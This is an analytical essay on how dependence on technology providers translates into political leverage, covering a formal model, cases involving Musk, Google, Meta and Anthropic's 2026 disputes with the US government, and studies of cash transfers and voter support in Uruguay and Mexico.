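In the January version, Khomyanin and Prüfer let the political activity weaken democracy, for example by spreading misinformation or undermining trust in the courts. In each round that the government tolerates it, γ falls by γ(1 − γ). The loss is greatest when γ is 0.5 and zero when γ is 0 or 1, which is why they find that middling democracies decline fastest. They chose the formula to fit research on instability in partly democratic states, so this finding is an assumption of the model, not a result. The formula also implies that a perfect democracy never declines, although they describe the decline as starting from one.

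As γ falls, the government needs the firm less, because it worries less about unserved voters, but it also cares less about the harm. The outcome depends on which of these changes faster. The table continues the worked example with two invented governments. Both start with a γ of 0.6, but as democracy weakens, one remains fairly concerned about the harm and the other soon stops caring.

| Round | γ | Most harm it would tolerate | Harm as felt by the concerned government | Harm as felt by the indifferent government |
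|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The concerned government bans the activity in the third round because the harm now exceeds the value of the firm's help, but by then little democracy is left. The indifferent government never bans it, and γ keeps falling towards zero. Erosion therefore does not always make a government more tolerant, as Khomyanin and Prüfer's abstract implies.

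The paper considers two remedies. Civil society groups can organise boycotts and lawsuits until the activity costs the owner more than it is worth, as long as their support grows faster than the repression they face. Governments can also fund independent public media, which raises γ again. Suppose this funding adds 0.16 to γ in every round. A country that starts at 0.9 loses 0.09 in the first round, which is less than the funding adds, so it recovers. A country that starts at 0.6 loses 0.24, so the funding only slows its decline, and it eventually settles at 0.2. This difference supports the paper's advice to act early.

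This part of the model has the least evidence behind it. Khomyanin and Prüfer cite studies linking social media to polarisation and public broadcasting to healthier democracies, but none of them measures what happens when a government tolerates a platform to keep a service.

### Musk and Brazil's Supreme Court

The main example is a dispute that began when Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X, Musk's social network, to block accounts accused of spreading misinformation, hate speech and attacks on democratic institutions. X complied at first, but in April 2024 Musk had the blocks removed and called the orders illegal censorship. After X failed to appoint a legal representative in the country, the court banned it nationwide and imposed fines that passed $3 million by September. It also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, because it considered the two companies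 a single economic group.

Starlink had about 300,000 users in Brazil, a country of more than 212 million people, and most Brazilians could get online some other way. But remote and Indigenous communities in the Amazon had no workable substitute, and government operations in those areas also used Starlink. The company told the telecommunications regulator that it would not block X until the court released its money. Khomyanin and Prüfer point out that this was not a threat to cut anyone off. When Starlink risked losing its licence, it blocked X. The court took millions of dollars from Starlink's and X's accounts, and X met all the court's demands before returning in October.

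Khomyanin and Prüfer list six conditions that make such a conflict more likely, and find all six in Brazil:

1. The country holds meaningful elections.
2. It is short of money or in a crisis.
3. The firm's technology is much better than the government's.
4. The firm or its owner is very rich.
5. The owner cares strongly about politics.
6. The firm has few assets in the country, and its owner lives elsewhere.

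The model was designed to explain this case, however, so the match does not test the theory. Musk also lost, so the model explains at most why he might have expected to win. The government in the model is an executive seeking re-election, whereas judges who did not have to face voters made the decisions in Brazil. Although Starlink had few assets in Brazil, it had a licence and enough money there for the court to use against it, so in Emerson's terms it depended on Brazil too.

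### Google, Meta and OpenAI

In 2020 Australia proposed a law that would make large technology firms pay news publishers for their content. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, citing "unmanageable financial and operational risk". Meta went further and removed news from Facebook for Australian users. Neither service was hard for ordinary users to replace, since they could use another search engine or go directly to a newspaper's website. Publishers had more to fear, because many of their readers arrived through links on Google and Facebook.

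Google stayed and signed agreements with publishers, and Meta restored news within days. Parliament passed the law in February 2021, but with late changes that allowed a platform to avoid the law's strictest rules by reaching enough agreements of its own. The government got money for publishers, and the companies kept more control over how much they paid and to whom. Meta stopped paying in 2024. The late changes are probably the clearest concession in any of these cases, and they concerned the companies' own costs. Neither company had asked Australia for anything unrelated to its business.

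OpenAI's dispute with the European Union in 2023 was much smaller. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe over the draft AI Act, which he considered over-regulation. European users of ChatGPT would have lost a popular product, but few of them needed it, and rival chatbots were available. According to the August version of Khomyanin and Prüfer's paper, EU officials refused to weaken the rules, and OpenAI then agreed to comply while continuing to negotiate. The failure of Altman's public remark is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's private lobbying was more successful.

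### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine depended on its provider far more than Australia or the EU did. After the Russian invasion damaged Ukraine's communications networks, Musk offered Starlink free to the government and the public, and the army began using it in combat. No other company had a comparable satellite network, and the government could not seize Starlink the way states once seized railways and telegraph stations.

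Accounts conflict over what Musk did with this control in 2022. *Starlink, the Cloud, and Corporate Dependency* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) says he switched off access in a chosen area during a planned attack, forcing Ukrainian troops to retreat. In 2023 the biographer Walter Isaacson gave a similar account of a drone attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Isaacson then corrected his account. In July 2025 Reuters reported that, in a separate incident, Musk ordered a shutdown during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in the Kherson region. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, called the report inaccurate. Khomyanin and Prüfer write only that Musk reportedly considered restricting access and that the service stayed open to the army.

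The refusal near Crimea is the best established of these events, since Musk and Isaacson now agree on it. The Kherson shutdown rests on unnamed sources, and the company denies it. In either case, a private businessman decided whether an army at war could communicate in a particular place, and he could do so without bargaining. He did not threaten the Ukrainian government or demand anything from it, so this was not a concession of the kind in the model.

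Governments can sometimes overrule Musk. During the war in Gaza, he announced that Starlink would connect recognised aid organisations after a communications blackout, but he dropped the plan under pressure from the Israeli government.

### Rivals, lost revenue and failed threats

The model has only one firm, and the government's only alternative is to build the service itself. Competition would considerably reduce the firm's leverage. In the worked example, the government loses the same amount for each percentage point of lost coverage, so a rival that could immediately replace half of the firm's supply at the same price would halve that leverage, and a rival that could replace all of the supply would eliminate it.

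A firm that leaves also loses money, and most shareholders would not accept this to serve the owner's politics. Private utilities have often threatened to leave or stop investing, but nearly always to get higher prices or easier terms. In the Indian state of Orissa, for example, the electricity company AES refused to make critical repairs after a cyclone because the cost did not fit its expected returns. Khomyanin and Prüfer found almost no documented case of a traditional utility using such a threat for a political purpose unrelated to its business. They regard Musk as highly unusual because he is rich enough to give up profit and willing to. If they are right, most providers will ask for lighter regulation, better contracts and lower taxes. A firm that wins enough of these concessions may still become very hard to govern.

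The failed threats in Brazil and Europe are evidence against the strongest versions of the claim. But these four cases are a poor basis for estimating how often threats succeed, because Khomyanin and Prüfer selected conflicts that had made headlines. In Game 5, when the firm has enough leverage, the government never imposes a ban and the firm never withdraws. An outsider who sees a ministry decide not to act can't tell whether it gave in to the firm or saw no reason to act. Evidence that a provider had won a concession without a public conflict would have to come from leaked documents, or from officials willing to say why they had dropped a plan.

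### Market power and lobbying

If economic power reliably became political power, there should be some trace of it in lobbying records. *Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023) looked for one in the United States, to test the common argument that large companies should be broken up because industries dominated by a few firms also come to dominate politics. It found that smaller firms had not lost their ability to lobby as industries became more concentrated, and that top firms did not put significantly more of their additional revenue into lobbying than other firms did. According to Fordham Law News' *ProMarket Prof Sepehr Shahshahani Co-Authors The Problem with Political Antitrust* (2023), industries with more concentrated markets did not have more concentrated lobbying or spend a larger share of their revenue on it.

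Other researchers have found a connection between concentration and lobbying. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti studied American companies between 1999 and 2017 and found that lobbying rose after mergers, though Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power* calls their evidence preliminary. Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against monopoly, reports from case studies that lobbying generally increases three to four years after concentration does. These results don't necessarily contradict McCarty and Shahshahani, since merged companies can lobby more while lobbying across the industry remains as widely spread as before. The findings on how much industries spend on lobbying are harder to reconcile.

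Looking beyond lobbying, Basihos studied 80 countries from 1990 to 2019 and attributed about a quarter of the decline in democracy to growing market power, according to Khomyanin and Prüfer. Many things change at once in national data, so other studies would need to support such a large estimate before anyone could rely on it.

The lobbying studies also do not measure leverage from dependence. A reply to McCarty and Shahshahani in The Sling, a competition policy publication, points out that wealthy interests can fund academic research or lawsuits, which rarely appear in lobbying records. The leverage of a provider that a government cannot do without may leave even less of a record, because it could come up in a single conversation about renewing a contract, or an official might think of it without being told. McCarty and Shahshahani accept that their results do not settle every concern about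 economic power, but the results do show that a large market share is weak evidence of political influence. It would be a mistake to infer AI companies' leverage over governments from their market shares.

### What an AI provider could demand

Of these cases, only OpenAI's remark about leaving Europe involved a company whose main product was AI, and OpenAI had the least leverage. A government that rents a general-purpose model can usually rent another, and when it can, the model gives the provider little or no leverage. When the US government and Anthropic fell out in 2026, the threats came from the government.

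The worked example much more closely resembles a benefits agency that has replaced most of its caseworkers with one supplier's AI system. Claimants would probably blame the government if their payments stopped. The supplier would also expect the relationship to last many years, the condition that makes its threat believable in Game 5. The supplier would be more likely to use this position to raise its price or avoid an inquiry into its errors than to help a favoured politician.

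Keeping some caseworkers would weaken the threat, and the model's worked example shows roughly how much. A government that built half of the planned coverage itself, instead of a third, would still serve 40% of the population after a withdrawal, and would tolerate harm only up to 0.48 instead of 0.57. It would also spend slightly less, because the price in the model rises with the amount it buys from the firm. A real agency would probably not save money this way, because it would be paying for staff and machines it hoped never to need.

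## When a government controls the provider

A government can decide who gets a private firm's service without owning the firm or running its machines. The firm is still the provider, but officials who can give it orders become the controller for the customers those orders cover. If a ministry forbids a bank to serve a certain charity, the bank's manager can't serve it even if she wants to.

### Four means of control

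An executive can command a provider, buy from it, punish it or license it. The table takes the United States as its example.

| Means | What the executive can do without a new law | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Make a firm accept and prioritise government orders, under laws written for defence or emergencies | The order has to fit the law, and the firm can sue |
| Purchase | Set the terms on which it will buy, and go elsewhere if the firm refuses | The firm can turn down the sale |
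| Punishment | Exclude the firm from government work, including work it does through contractors | The law defines the grounds, and the constitution protects critics from retaliation |
| Licence | Forbid the firm to supply certain customers without an official's permission | The firm can sue, but judges tend to defer to the executive on national security |

A government can use a command to obtain a service for itself, and a licence requirement to gain power over other people's access. Purchasing gives an executive little control if it is one customer among thousands. Punishing a firm that refuses can also influence other firms, because they see what happens to it.

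The legislature does not vote each time an official uses one of these powers, because it granted them earlier, often for other purposes. Congress passed the Defense Production Act, the main American law for commanding suppliers, in 1950, during the Korean War. In 2010 it passed one of the laws since used against AI companies, because it feared that foreign enemies would sabotage military electronics.

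In the first half of 2026 the US government used or threatened all four means against one company, Anthropic.

### Anthropic's contract and the two refused uses

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while these limits were in force.

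In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on the use of its AI model, Claude, and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

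Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon wanted neither of these things, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should decide what the military does than about what it would do.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, and shut it out of government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

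Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar agencies to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed a formal designation on 3 March.

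OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater", though he was judging a rival. Toh and Mullins write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that the Pentagon's deals with other AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. By changing suppliers, the Pentagon seems to have obtained much of what Anthropic had refused.

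### Who depended on whom

The government's timetable for dropping Claude is some evidence of where it depended on it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. One company that used Claude for Food and Drug Administration work switched to a competing model. These users could apparently give up Claude easily, at least for a while. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to stop using it, which suggests that they depended on it more.

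Even that may have been too short. Toh and Mullins cite news reports that the military relied more on OpenAI's models but struggled to remove Claude from critical systems, and in October they still considered it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Claude was the first such model on classified networks. It is also part of the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to choose targets. Taxpayers funded Maven's development, but the software company Palantir owns it, so removing Claude may require work by a second supplier. The same programme had replaced a supplier more smoothly before. Google withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir quickly took over the contract.

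However, Anthropic could not have switched Claude off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence contradicting the company's statement that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Its two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing on military systems. A deployed model stays the same until it is replaced, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it. So Anthropic had little or no capacity for selective withdrawal from the military. It could refuse to sell the next version, or train that version to behave differently, which is the danger the government's lawyers eventually stressed.

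Anthropic also depended on the government for more than the contract's revenue. The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the full set of penalties would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted it about the designation. However, Anthropic made the revenue estimate while seeking a court's protection, and investors do not seem to have worried for long, as its reported valuation had passed $900 billion by September.

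In Emerson's terms, each side had power over the other. The Pentagon needed Claude badly enough to keep negotiating after the designation. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo that justified the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". But most of the government's power over Anthropic came from its ability to frighten the company's other customers, an ability that a private buyer with an equally large contract would not have had.

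### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge each designation in a separate court. It filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post, and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's access to AI during a war than to one company's finances. They upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

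The table draws on Lin's order and, for the appeals court, on the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Section 4713, on federal supply chains |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
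| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No |
| Whether the government was retaliating against speech | Yes | No, it was responding to a contract dispute |
| Whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes | No, a hearing afterwards was enough |

The courts differed over motive because the two laws are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. The courts drew different conclusions about retaliation from similar events. Lin pointed to the insults in the announcements, passages in Michael's memo about Anthropic's conduct in the press, and the two years in which the Pentagon had accepted the limits without complaint. The appeals judges thought the Pentagon's long tolerance of Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety showed that the refused clause, not the campaigning, had caused the break.

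Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedure. The official responsible for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did so while negotiating the contract. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

As a result, the Pentagon may remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work. The D.C. ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had announced no decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C.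 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Elected officials and private limits

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that a private company should not set limits on an elected government. Voters can remove a president, but did not choose Amodei and can't dismiss him. Michael told reporters that one private company could not be in charge of the military's rules. Thayer (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026) writes that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a critical supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. According to Michael, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon phone the company for permission when it needed an exception. That would leave an officer without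 full command of his forces during an attack, because he might need a supplier's permission to act.

This argument is weak because it relies on the word "lawful". The executive is usually the first to decide what the law allows its own agencies to do, and it may decide in secret. If the law on surveillance is out of date, as Amodei claimed, a promise to obey it protects people less than it seems to. A company's refusal may then be one of the few obstacles left, although the company has no democratic authority to obstruct the government.

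Critics of the Pentagon argue that the executive branch should not punish a supplier for setting limits. National Review's April article *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the designation bullying and doubted that anyone seriously believed Anthropic would commit sabotage. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act supports that doubt, because using it would have treated the company as essential to national security. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced terms officials disliked, even if the terms were lawful and the contractor acted in good faith.

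The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to one. The argument for elected government therefore justifies ending the contract. It is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's wider order, under which a company that sells boots to the army would have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order this wider boycott, and the D.C. Circuit upheld only the narrower exclusion.

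The narrower power is still very broad. *National Law Review* suggests that the government could now designate an online software supplier simply because it can cut off customers who do not pay. If that is right, the ability to withdraw a service is now a legal ground for excluding its provider. This power could protect a government from a supplier with too much leverage. But nearly every online service can cut off customers who do not pay, so officials could also use the power against almost any software company they disliked.

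### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, users everywhere lost access to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had used its export-control powers to bar the company from providing the models to foreign nationals, as Fortune (2026) reported. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. American export rules have long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a kind of export.

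CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone to be sure of complying. The company could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). If AI companies now build nationality checks to avoid a repeat, the government will find it politically much easier to cut off foreigners alone, because American customers will no longer lose access and complain.

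The government was concerned about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm calls the directive the first known use of export controls of its kind.

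Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day. The suspension had lasted 18 days. Most users probably lost little, because older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, had remained available. An organisation that had built its work around Fable 5's newest abilities would have lost more.

Access returned after weeks of negotiation between the company and the government, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, citing CNBC. In July CNBC reported that a new arrangement might give the White House a decisive say over which companies got early access to the most advanced models. OpenAI had already said that, in response to government requests, it would offer its new models only to "trusted partners". A White House official denied that the government approved or rejected releases and said that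 all cooperation was voluntary. Trump's June executive order also only asked companies to let the government test models early. But after Anthropic lost its two best products for 18 days, other companies might hesitate to refuse such requests.

### Customers in other countries

Foreign control of access to AI has been a concern at the G7, a group of seven large democracies. For every member except the United States, an order from the US government is a foreign order. A company in London or Tokyo has fewer ways to influence the American president than one in Texas.

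In an earlier case, in February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions made it illegal for American companies to provide him with services. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

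Microsoft responded that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Its statement left unclear whether the company or the court had made the final decision. Either way, Khan lost the account because of an American sanction. If the court disconnected him to protect its other accounts, the sanction worked without the US government having to order the disconnection.

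The case shows that a government can reach an individual through a provider, but it is little evidence of how much harm that would do, because Khan could replace his email quickly. The court as a whole had more to lose, because it did most of its office work on Microsoft's software. Later in 2025 the court decided to move to a German alternative.

AI customers abroad can also switch to other suppliers, which is one of Emerson's ways of reducing dependence. According to the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a model, Kimi K3, that came close to the leading American models in independent tests. Every time Washington restricts access, foreign customers have more reason to adopt such models, so an executive that uses this power often may weaken it.

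### Whether state control adds accountability

State control makes a provider accountable in one sense, because the government can penalise it. Without that control, a company that released a dangerous model and ignored complaints would answer mainly to its customers and shareholders. Anthropic itself said in June that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was fair, transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

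The public gains accountability only if the officials who control the provider have to answer for how they use it. The four means of control differ in this respect. A supplier can refuse the terms of a purchase, as Anthropic did. The punishment was imposed through written orders that judges could examine, and Judge Lin suspended them within a month. Nobody tested the power to command. The licence requirement took effect at once and ended in a private negotiation, without detailed reasons that outsiders could assess.

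On this evidence, state control in 2026 did more to increase the executive's power than to make AI companies answerable to the public. The increase was limited because a court stopped the broadest measures and most users could use other models. Both limits could weaken. Judges examined the Pentagon's conduct only because Anthropic sued, risking more of its government business. A provider that quietly lets officials help decide whom it serves has no reason to sue, and a customer refused access may never learn who made the decision.

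## Whether people support those who serve them

The American disputes of 2026 centred on contracts, orders and licences, and the public had little part in them. Whoever controls a service could also gain power through popular support. The service's users might support its controller for four reasons, only one of which requires them to depend on the service.

### Four reasons for support

- **Gratitude.** People want to repay a favour. A farmer votes for the party that brought electricity to his village because it would feel wrong not to.
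- **Judgement of competence.** People take good service as a sign that someone can do the job, or cares about people like them. The farmer expects the party that built the power line to build a decent road as well.
- **Fear of loss.** People expect the service to stop or get worse if the controller loses power. The farmer thinks the other party would end the subsidy that lets him afford electricity.
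- **Identification.** People come to see the provider as part of who they are. The farmer's family has always belonged to the party, and he takes criticism of it personally.

Someone may have all four reasons at once and may give an interviewer whichever sounds best, so how people act when circumstances change is better evidence than what they say in interviews.

| Reason | If the service ends for good | If a rival credibly promises the same service | If the service gets worse |
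|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | Support fades slowly | Little change | Little change at first |
| Judgement of competence | Support lasts until people learn something new | Support falls if the rival seems as able | Support falls |
| Fear of loss | Support disappears | Support disappears | Support lasts as long as people need the service |
| Identification | Support lasts | Little change | People make excuses for the provider |

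Gratitude and identification look alike in most of these situations. They differ more on matters unrelated to the service. For example, a person who identifies with a company may defend it in a tax dispute.

Of the reasons people might support those who serve them, only fear of losing the service requires dependence in Emerson's sense. People can be grateful for a gift they could easily have bought themselves, but they have no reason to fear losing something they can replace at once. Evidence that people support those who give them things therefore does not by itself show that dependence produces support.

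### Uruguay's cash transfers

The best evidence comes from public benefits that governments paid under fixed rules, without asking for votes in return. In March 2005, after a severe economic crisis, the Frente Amplio, a left-wing coalition, took office in Uruguay for the first time. It soon started PANES, a temporary programme that paid poor households about $70 a month, more than half of applicants' average reported income. Nearly a tenth of the country's households received the payments.

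*Government transfers and political support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) estimated how the payments affected people's politics. Officials gave each applicant household a score that predicted its income from facts such as schooling, overcrowding and ownership of a car or refrigerator. Households below a cutoff got the money. Those just above and just below it were otherwise almost the same, so any sharp difference in their politics probably came from the programme. Cheating was very unlikely, because researchers wrote the formula only after interviewers had collected the answers.

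In the 2009 working paper, Manacorda and colleagues compared 1,942 households near the cutoff. University interviewers asked whether the government was worse than the previous one (scored 0), the same (½) or better (1). Households just below the cutoff averaged about 0.91 and those just above it about 0.77. The published estimate is a gain of 11 to 13 percentage points, depending on the method. In early 2008, a few months after the programme ended, the gap was still 8 to 12 points.

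Fear of loss does not explain this well. In 2007 only 3% of recipients believed the programme was permanent. Its replacement covered about 55% of households on each side of the cutoff, so former recipients had little more to lose from a change of government than their neighbours did. More former recipients than neighbours still had a card for buying food, but the gap remained about 8 points when the researchers left out households with a card. Higher income does not explain the gap either, since former recipients' incomes were 18% higher than their neighbours' in 2007 but about the same in 2008.

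Manacorda and colleagues explain the lasting support with a model in which voters don't know whom a government wants to help and learn from what they receive. Suppose a household expects $45 a month before the programme starts and gives this guess half the weight of what it actually receives. If it then receives $70, it will expect (0.5 × 45 + 70) / 1.5, or about $62, in future. If it receives nothing, it will expect about $15. The researchers used the gap in support in 2007 to estimate how much these expectations mattered. The model predicted that 74.4% of former recipients would favour the government in 2008, compared with an actual figure of 74.6%.

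This is a close match, but the researchers took the level of support among other households from the 2008 survey, so the model had to predict only the gap between the groups. Gratitude that slowly faded would also fit the results, and the researchers say they cannot rule it out. They measured opinions rather than votes because Uruguay held no national election during the study. The government may have lost support among richer people whose taxes paid for the programme.

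### Mexico's Progresa

Mexico launched Progresa in 1997. The program paid mothers in poor rural families an average of $35 a month, about a quarter of household income, as long as their children went to school and the family had regular medical checkups. From 1998, families received materials stating that payments did not depend on supporting any party.

To evaluate the programme, officials randomly chose 320 villages to join in September 1998 and made another 186 wait until January 2000. By the presidential election of July 2000, the early villages had been in the programme for 21 months and the late ones for six. *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (De La O, 2013) compared 417 voting precincts containing these villages. Turnout was 5 percentage points higher in the early precincts, and the share of adults who voted for the governing party, the PRI, was 3.7 points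 higher. Opposition parties got the same share in both groups. De La O concluded that the programme had brought PRI supporters to the polls but had not won over supporters of other parties.

She also argued that threats could not explain the result. Both groups were receiving money by election day, so a threat to stop it should have worked on both. The PRI had sent about the same number of observers to polling stations in each group, so it did not seem to be concentrating on the early villages. This argument is good against deliberate threats but weaker against fear of loss, since a family that has relied on a payment for 21 months may find losing it harder than one that has had it for six. In any case, the PRI lost the presidency that year after seven decades in power.

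Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, reanalysed the experiment and found no effect on support for the governing party. Their result differs from De La O's largely because De La O had assigned villages to the wrong precincts. She matched them by name, but the census and electoral offices often used different names for one village or the same name for several.

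In a 2018 appendix, Imai and colleagues give an example from the state of San Luis Potosí. The six villages in one precinct had populations of 4, 82, 1, 2, 1 and 7, but name matching had added a city of more than 100,000 people. De La O measured turnout and votes as shares of the adult population, so an error in the population makes both shares wrong. By their count, the total population was wrong in 71.3% of her precincts. When they located villages by coordinates instead, the programme had no statistically significant effect on turnout or on the PRI's vote.

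Imai and colleagues also ran their own large experiment on Seguro Popular, a Mexican health insurance programme, and found no effect on support for the governing party in the 2006 election. *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending, and voting preferences in rural Mexico* (Niño-Zarazúa and Filipovich) found no effect of Progresa in 2000 or 2012, and a negative effect in 2006. Together, these results leave little reason to rely on De La O's estimate.

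However, they do not prove that the true effect was zero. In one of the simpler checks in the appendix, the estimated effect of Seguro Popular on the governing party's vote share was −0.9 points, with a standard error of 2.2. A loss of 5 points or a gain of 3 would also be compatible with that result.

### Why the findings conflict

Even without the mapping errors, the studies could have reached different results because they made different comparisons. The Uruguay study compared families who had received money with families who had not. In Mexico, every village in the experiment was in the programme by election day, so the comparison was between villages that had received payments for 21 months and villages that had received them for six. If six months of payments produced as much goodwill as 21, the experiment would show no difference even if Progresa had won the PRI many votes.

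The Mexican comparison was also blurred because precincts contained about six villages on average, and most had only one from the experiment. By De La O's count, 86% of recipient households in the early precincts had joined early, but so had 52% in the late ones. The two countries' results also measure different things, and telling an interviewer that the government is better than the previous one takes much less effort than going out to vote for it.

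People in Uruguay also had a clearer idea of whom to thank. A new government had created a ministry, started the programme within weeks and advertised it heavily. In Mexico, officials told families that no party could give or withhold the money, and Congress approved the budget. Imai and colleagues ask why voters would reward a party for spending it had no discretion over, especially when all the major parties had supported the law.

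Evidence on other programmes suggests that voters sometimes reward the politicians behind a policy that follows fixed rules. Larreguy, Marshall and Trucco (2018) studied a federal programme that gave land titles to nearly 2.2 million urban households in Mexico over 35 years. The programme weakened politicians' ability to trade favours for votes, and voters rewarded the incumbents responsible for it. A family with a secure title needs fewer favours from officials, so in this case politicians gained support by making people less dependent on them.

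Losing a benefit may affect votes more than gaining one. Baumgartner reports in *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* that larger cash transfers in Brazil raised turnout but won incumbents little lasting support, while voters appear to have punished incumbents when benefits were lost. This is some evidence that fear of loss can drive political support, because people who react strongly to losing a benefit have a reason to vote for whoever seems likely to protect it. The same reaction also makes withdrawing a service risky for an elected controller, whom voters may blame.

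Whether an AI service wins public support for its supplier depends heavily on who gets the credit. In Uruguay, recipients had much more confidence in the ministry that ran the programme, by 19 points on the same kind of scale, but not significantly more in the social security agency that paid out the money. If an AI system pays a claimant on time, she will probably credit the ministry too, and may never learn which company supplied the system. A chatbot shows its company's name on the screen, but most people could replace it within minutes. The AI services that are hardest to replace may therefore win very little public support for their suppliers, but a good deal for the government in office.

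### Platforms and their users

Companies that serve the public directly can more easily get credit for their services. Culpepper and Thelen (2020) argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* that this gives some of them a distinct kind of influence, which they call platform power. A company has this power when large numbers of consumers depend on it for access to goods, services and information, on terms it sets. Culpepper and Thelen think politicians defer to such a company mainly because its users would oppose rules that threatened the service, and less because of lobbying or campaign donations.

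When people support a company that serves them, politicians fear their own voters, rather than fearing that investors will hold back investment, as in Lindblom's account of business power. Thelen studies how companies mobilise these voters. Good Authority's interview with her, *Uber wants to limit its drivers rights in California*, presents user loyalty as Uber's secret political weapon.

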